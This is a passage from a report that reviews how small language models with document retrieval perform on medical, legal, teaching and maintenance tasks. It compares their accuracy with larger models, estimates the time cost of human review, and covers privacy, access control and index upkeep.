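Bad evidence can mislead models of every size. Wind and colleagues also gave all the models a report compiled by a longer, multi-step search. On one neuroradiology question, 29% of the models chose a high-risk answer from memory, 12% did so after the simple search and 91% after reading the report. When the models answered from memory, their confidence, measured by how consistently they repeated an answer, averaged 88% on high-risk errors and 95% on correct answers, so a reviewer could not have relied on it to spot such errors.

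Small models do much worse when they have to write a full answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts grade answers by Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team listed the facts that a good answer needed, about ten per question, and the experts checked whether the search found them and whether the answers included them. The table also shows accuracy on a larger set of 308 exam-style questions.

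| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, no passages | Llama 3.1 8B, passages | GPT-4o, no passages | GPT-4o, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated factual as a whole | 39.5% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Exam-style questions answered correctly | 49.4% | 45.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |

Retrieval did not help Llama or GPT-4o, mainly because the search was poor. Only 22% of the 16 passages per question were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. When the search missed the evidence for a needed fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it had no passages. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 58.1% without passages to 56.4%. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

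Llama's references would also have misled a reviewer. About a third of them did not come from the retrieved passages, and the team could not verify the existence of 77% of a sample of these. If the sample is typical, about 25% of Llama's references may be invented, compared with 1–2% of GPT-4o's.

Kim and colleagues then improved the search. The program used the model's written reasoning as the search query, and a filter trained on the experts' judgements removed irrelevant passages. Averaged over five medical question sets, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 6.6 points over answering without passages. The gain was 2.6 points for the 70B version and 0.5 for GPT-4o, but the newer GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by a point. The method can still fail when the model's first guess is wrong. In one child's case, Llama's first guess was parvovirus, so the program searched for that and missed the evidence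 for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

Most expert-graded tests on clinical guidelines use larger models. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a search over 300 guidelines from NICE, the body that sets clinical guidance in England. The search returned the right passage in its top ten results for 99.1% of 7,901 queries, and seven clinical experts rated 98.7% of GPT-4.1's answers accurate. Finding a single recommendation is much easier than finding the ten or so facts that each of Kim and colleagues' questions required. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three experts graded answers to 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer, but the smallest of the named open models has 24 billion parameters.

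Some medical papers also use "small" more loosely. Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Practical Considerations of Large and Small Language Models*, report that a small model with retrieval beat GPT-4o on ten rheumatology cases. They count models of up to 100 billion parameters as small, and the winner, Mixtral 8x7B, is far above this report's limit. *PACE-RAG* (2026) uses a model within that limit, Qwen3 8B, to recommend drugs. It beat Qwen2.5 models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, and specialists rated its recommendations as good as or better than those of a plain guideline search in 76% of comparisons. The result reflects the retrieval method as well as the model, and the main scores measure agreement with what doctors had prescribed, which may not always have been the best choice.

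### Law

Small models do fairly well at interpreting single contract clauses. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) compared open models with GPT-4o-mini on three sets of labelled legal texts, without expert graders. In the easiest task, the model had to decide whether a contract clause supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. Averaged over five ways of prompting, the best three small models scored 67% to 69%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 77%.

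In the second task, the models read part of a court opinion and chose the holding of a cited case from five options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58% and GPT-4o-mini 62%. In the third, they had to identify which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, and no model named the exact set in more than 6.3% of cases.

Vaddi's retrieval supplied three similar passages from the datasets' training examples, not the governing law. Averaged over all the models, these passages raised accuracy on contracts by 5 to 6 points and lowered it on holdings by 8 to 9. A passage about a similar case probably draws the model towards that case's holding. The 9-billion-parameter Nemotron came last overall, partly because 30% of its replies on contracts contained no usable label.

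Small models should not do the searching themselves, because they can do it less accurately than a keyword search. On two legal tasks in *LooGLE v2* (2025), a test of long documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19% and GLM 9B 34%, while keyword search with BM25 scored 42% and GPT-4.1 scored 77%.

Even dedicated search programs have trouble finding relevant case law. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) contains 532 questions based on Canadian court decisions, with answers by law students and a paralegal. One question came from a person whose former partner kept entering the house uninvited. Two of the search systems returned a case in which police had entered a murder suspect's home without permission. The text is similar, but the roles are reversed and the legal issue is different. The best system found 46% of the reference cases in its top ten results, and BM25 found 19%.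 These figures somewhat understate performance, because several cases can support the same answer, and experts who reviewed 30 of the questions judged some of the results scored as wrong to be relevant.

Between 8% and 29% of the claims in the generated answers had no support in the retrieved decisions. Larger models have this problem too. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for AI systems customized for legal work.

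### Teaching, public services and maintenance

A teacher marking a report against a rubric already has the report, so the model doesn't need to search for it. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) reports no substantial loss of quality when smaller models are used for this marking instead of larger ones. The models ran on consumer graphics cards without fine-tuning. The method worked best for criteria tied to evidence that is easy to identify in the report, which is consistent with the reading tests on news articles. The paper presents the method as support for teachers, not as a replacement for their assessment.

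Less evidence is available for public services. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) came out of a partnership with ARTE, the Portuguese agency that runs the government website gov.pt and its chatbot. Such a partnership brings researchers close to a real service, but they still need to measure how often citizens get a wrong answer about a permit or a benefit.

Ha and colleagues cite earlier research that technicians often have to consult several manuals, and several sections of each, for one maintenance task. Small models fall furthest behind on questions that require several documents. Technicians are also less willing to open the manual when searching takes too long, so a system that only finds the right page could reduce errors even if the technician ignores the model's answer. It is still unknown whether this happens in a hangar.

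### Prepared questions and daily use

All the results above come from prepared questions, existing records or finished documents. None of these studies measured what happened to patients, clients or machines after staff relied on a small model with retrieval.

The dermatology test by Kim and colleagues comes closest to a trial in a working setting, though no doctor used the models' suggestions to treat anyone. The models suggested diagnoses from the clinical notes of 2,019 past consultations in the Yale New Haven Health System. With the improved search, the first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis more often than without retrieval, by 10.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.3 points for the 70B version. Dermatologists also reviewed suggestions for 40 cases without knowing which method had produced them. The top three included an appropriate diagnosis in 85% of cases with the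 improved search and 72.5% without retrieval, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. With or without retrieval, the suggestions missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

Lewis and colleagues describe a field study of a large provider's tool, run by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, and covering more than 39,000 patient visits. The tool received the reason for the visit and summaries of the relevant guidelines. Clinicians who had access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. The result may not hold for an 8-billion-parameter model that includes fewer of the necessary facts in its answers.

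Kim and colleagues cite a randomized study of diagnostic reasoning in which better model output did not necessarily improve doctors' decisions. A field trial of a small model would therefore have to record what staff did with its answers, including how often they accepted a wrong one.

### Does retrieval close the gap to larger models?

The table compares the larger model's lead with and without documents, calculated from the scores in each study. Leads are in percentage points, except for the imaging guidelines, where they are in hundredths of F1.

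| Test | Small and larger model | Gap without documents | Gap with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging guidelines | MedGemma 4B, GPT-4.1 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Radiology, clinician's explanation | Qwen3 4B, Mistral Large 3 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Radiology, Radiopaedia search | Qwen3 4B, Mistral Large 3 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Radiology, Radiopaedia search | Llama 3 8B, Mistral Large 3 | 12.8 | 17.3 |
| Medical exam-style questions, ordinary search | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o | 21.7 | 24.7 |
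| Three legal tasks, similar examples | Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Domain documents greatly narrow the gap when they state the answer and the search finds them. An ordinary search over a broad collection barely changes it, and the differences of one to five points in the last four rows could be due to chance in tests of this size. An organization with a well-kept set of guidelines can therefore expect more from a small model than an organization that searches a general medical library.

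Whether a small model is good enough to use with review also depends on how long the review takes. If a reviewer catches every error and redoes those answers by hand, the average time per question is

time = checking time + share of wrong answers × time to do the task by hand

The system saves time only if the time to check an answer, divided by the time to do the task by hand, is less than the share of answers that are right. Suppose finding a recommendation in a guideline takes six minutes by hand and checking the cited passage takes one. A model that is right 75% of the time then cuts the average to 2.5 minutes, including the time to redo wrong answers by hand. Suppose instead that finding and reading the precedents for a legal question takes an hour, and checking a model's answer takes 40 minutes because the lawyer still has to read the cases. A model that is right half the time then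 raises the average to 70 minutes.

By this measure, small models look useful for finding a guideline recommendation, comparing a clause with a statement and marking explicit rubric criteria, if a person checks the result. They are not reliable enough for open medical advice, unaided diagnosis or choosing precedents. The calculation is also too favorable to medical answers, because reviewers miss some errors. Checking the cited page can reveal a wrong dose, but not a warning that the model left out.

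### What local operation protects

Some institutions allow only models that keep questions and documents in-house. For the Yale records, Kim and colleagues could use only models that ran in the institution's approved computing environment, which ruled out GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

Running a language model locally keeps data private only if every other component is local too. *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (2025) describes course assistants that answer from 726 lecture slides and other readings. GPT-4o mini described the images on the slides and an OpenAI model computed the embeddings, so the teaching material went to OpenAI whichever model wrote the answers. In the Canadian law test, an open embedding model came close to the best system, but it was used with a commercial reranker and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drafted answers for the search. Palanisamy and colleagues'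 definition of on-device retrieval includes systems that search on the device but send the passages to a cloud model. A buyer should ask where each step runs, including the steps that prepare the index.

Documents can also reach the wrong people inside an organization. Suppose the pump manual and the supplier contracts share one index. A visiting contractor asks about valve DV-14, the search returns a page from a contract, and the answer reveals what the factory paid. Telling the model in the prompt to keep prices secret is weak protection, because the model already has the text. The search program should exclude every document the user isn't allowed to open before it ranks the rest.

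Palanisamy and colleagues list several other leaks. An attacker may be able to work out from the answers whether a certain document is in the collection. In a clinic's system, the presence of a letter about a patient could reveal an illness. Query logs show what staff are working on, and embeddings can reveal information about the text they represent. A copy of the index therefore needs the same protection as the documents, and the theft of a laptop that holds both is a data breach unless its disk is encrypted. Anyone with access to the device could also alter the index, for instance by inserting a false torque value.

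### Upkeep

The provider of a hosted service repairs its software, watches for outages and can detect misuse across many customers. A local operator has to arrange all of this, but also decides when the model changes. Vaddi warns that providers may update a hosted model without notice.

Most of the routine work concerns the documents. *Companies can build RAG in days* (Sayyad, 2026) gives the example of a product called "Enterprise Security Gateway" in one file, "ESG" in another and "the gateway" in a third. The product's limits are in a spreadsheet that the indexing program misread, and a better embedding model would not correct that error. Someone has to decide which document is authoritative and check that the program has read the tables correctly.

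Sayyad also recommends testing the search separately from the final answer, since a new prompt is unlikely to help if the right page never reached the model. Kim and colleagues advise comparing the system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search, the collection or the intended use changes. For the maintenance system, a few hundred questions with known page numbers would work for both tests.

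Errors are hard to notice when every user has a separate copy. Suppose 60 factory technicians each ask ten questions a day on their own laptops, and 1% of the answers are wrong. Together they get six wrong answers a day, but each technician sees only one every ten working days on average and may dismiss it as a one-off mistake. The pattern becomes visible only if the laptops send their logs, or at least the users' corrections, to someone who reads them. Laptops that work offline can send these when they next connect, and should fetch new manuals at the same time. The program can refuse to answer from an index that has gone too long without an update.

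A useful log entry contains the question, the answer, the model version, and the passages with their revision dates. These details matter most after an incident. If a technician discovers that the index still held the old page for DV-14, which gave a torque of 54 N·m, the operator has to find everyone who received that value and have the bolts checked. The log is sensitive because it also records who asked each question, so the operator should restrict who can read it and delete entries once the organization no longer needs them.
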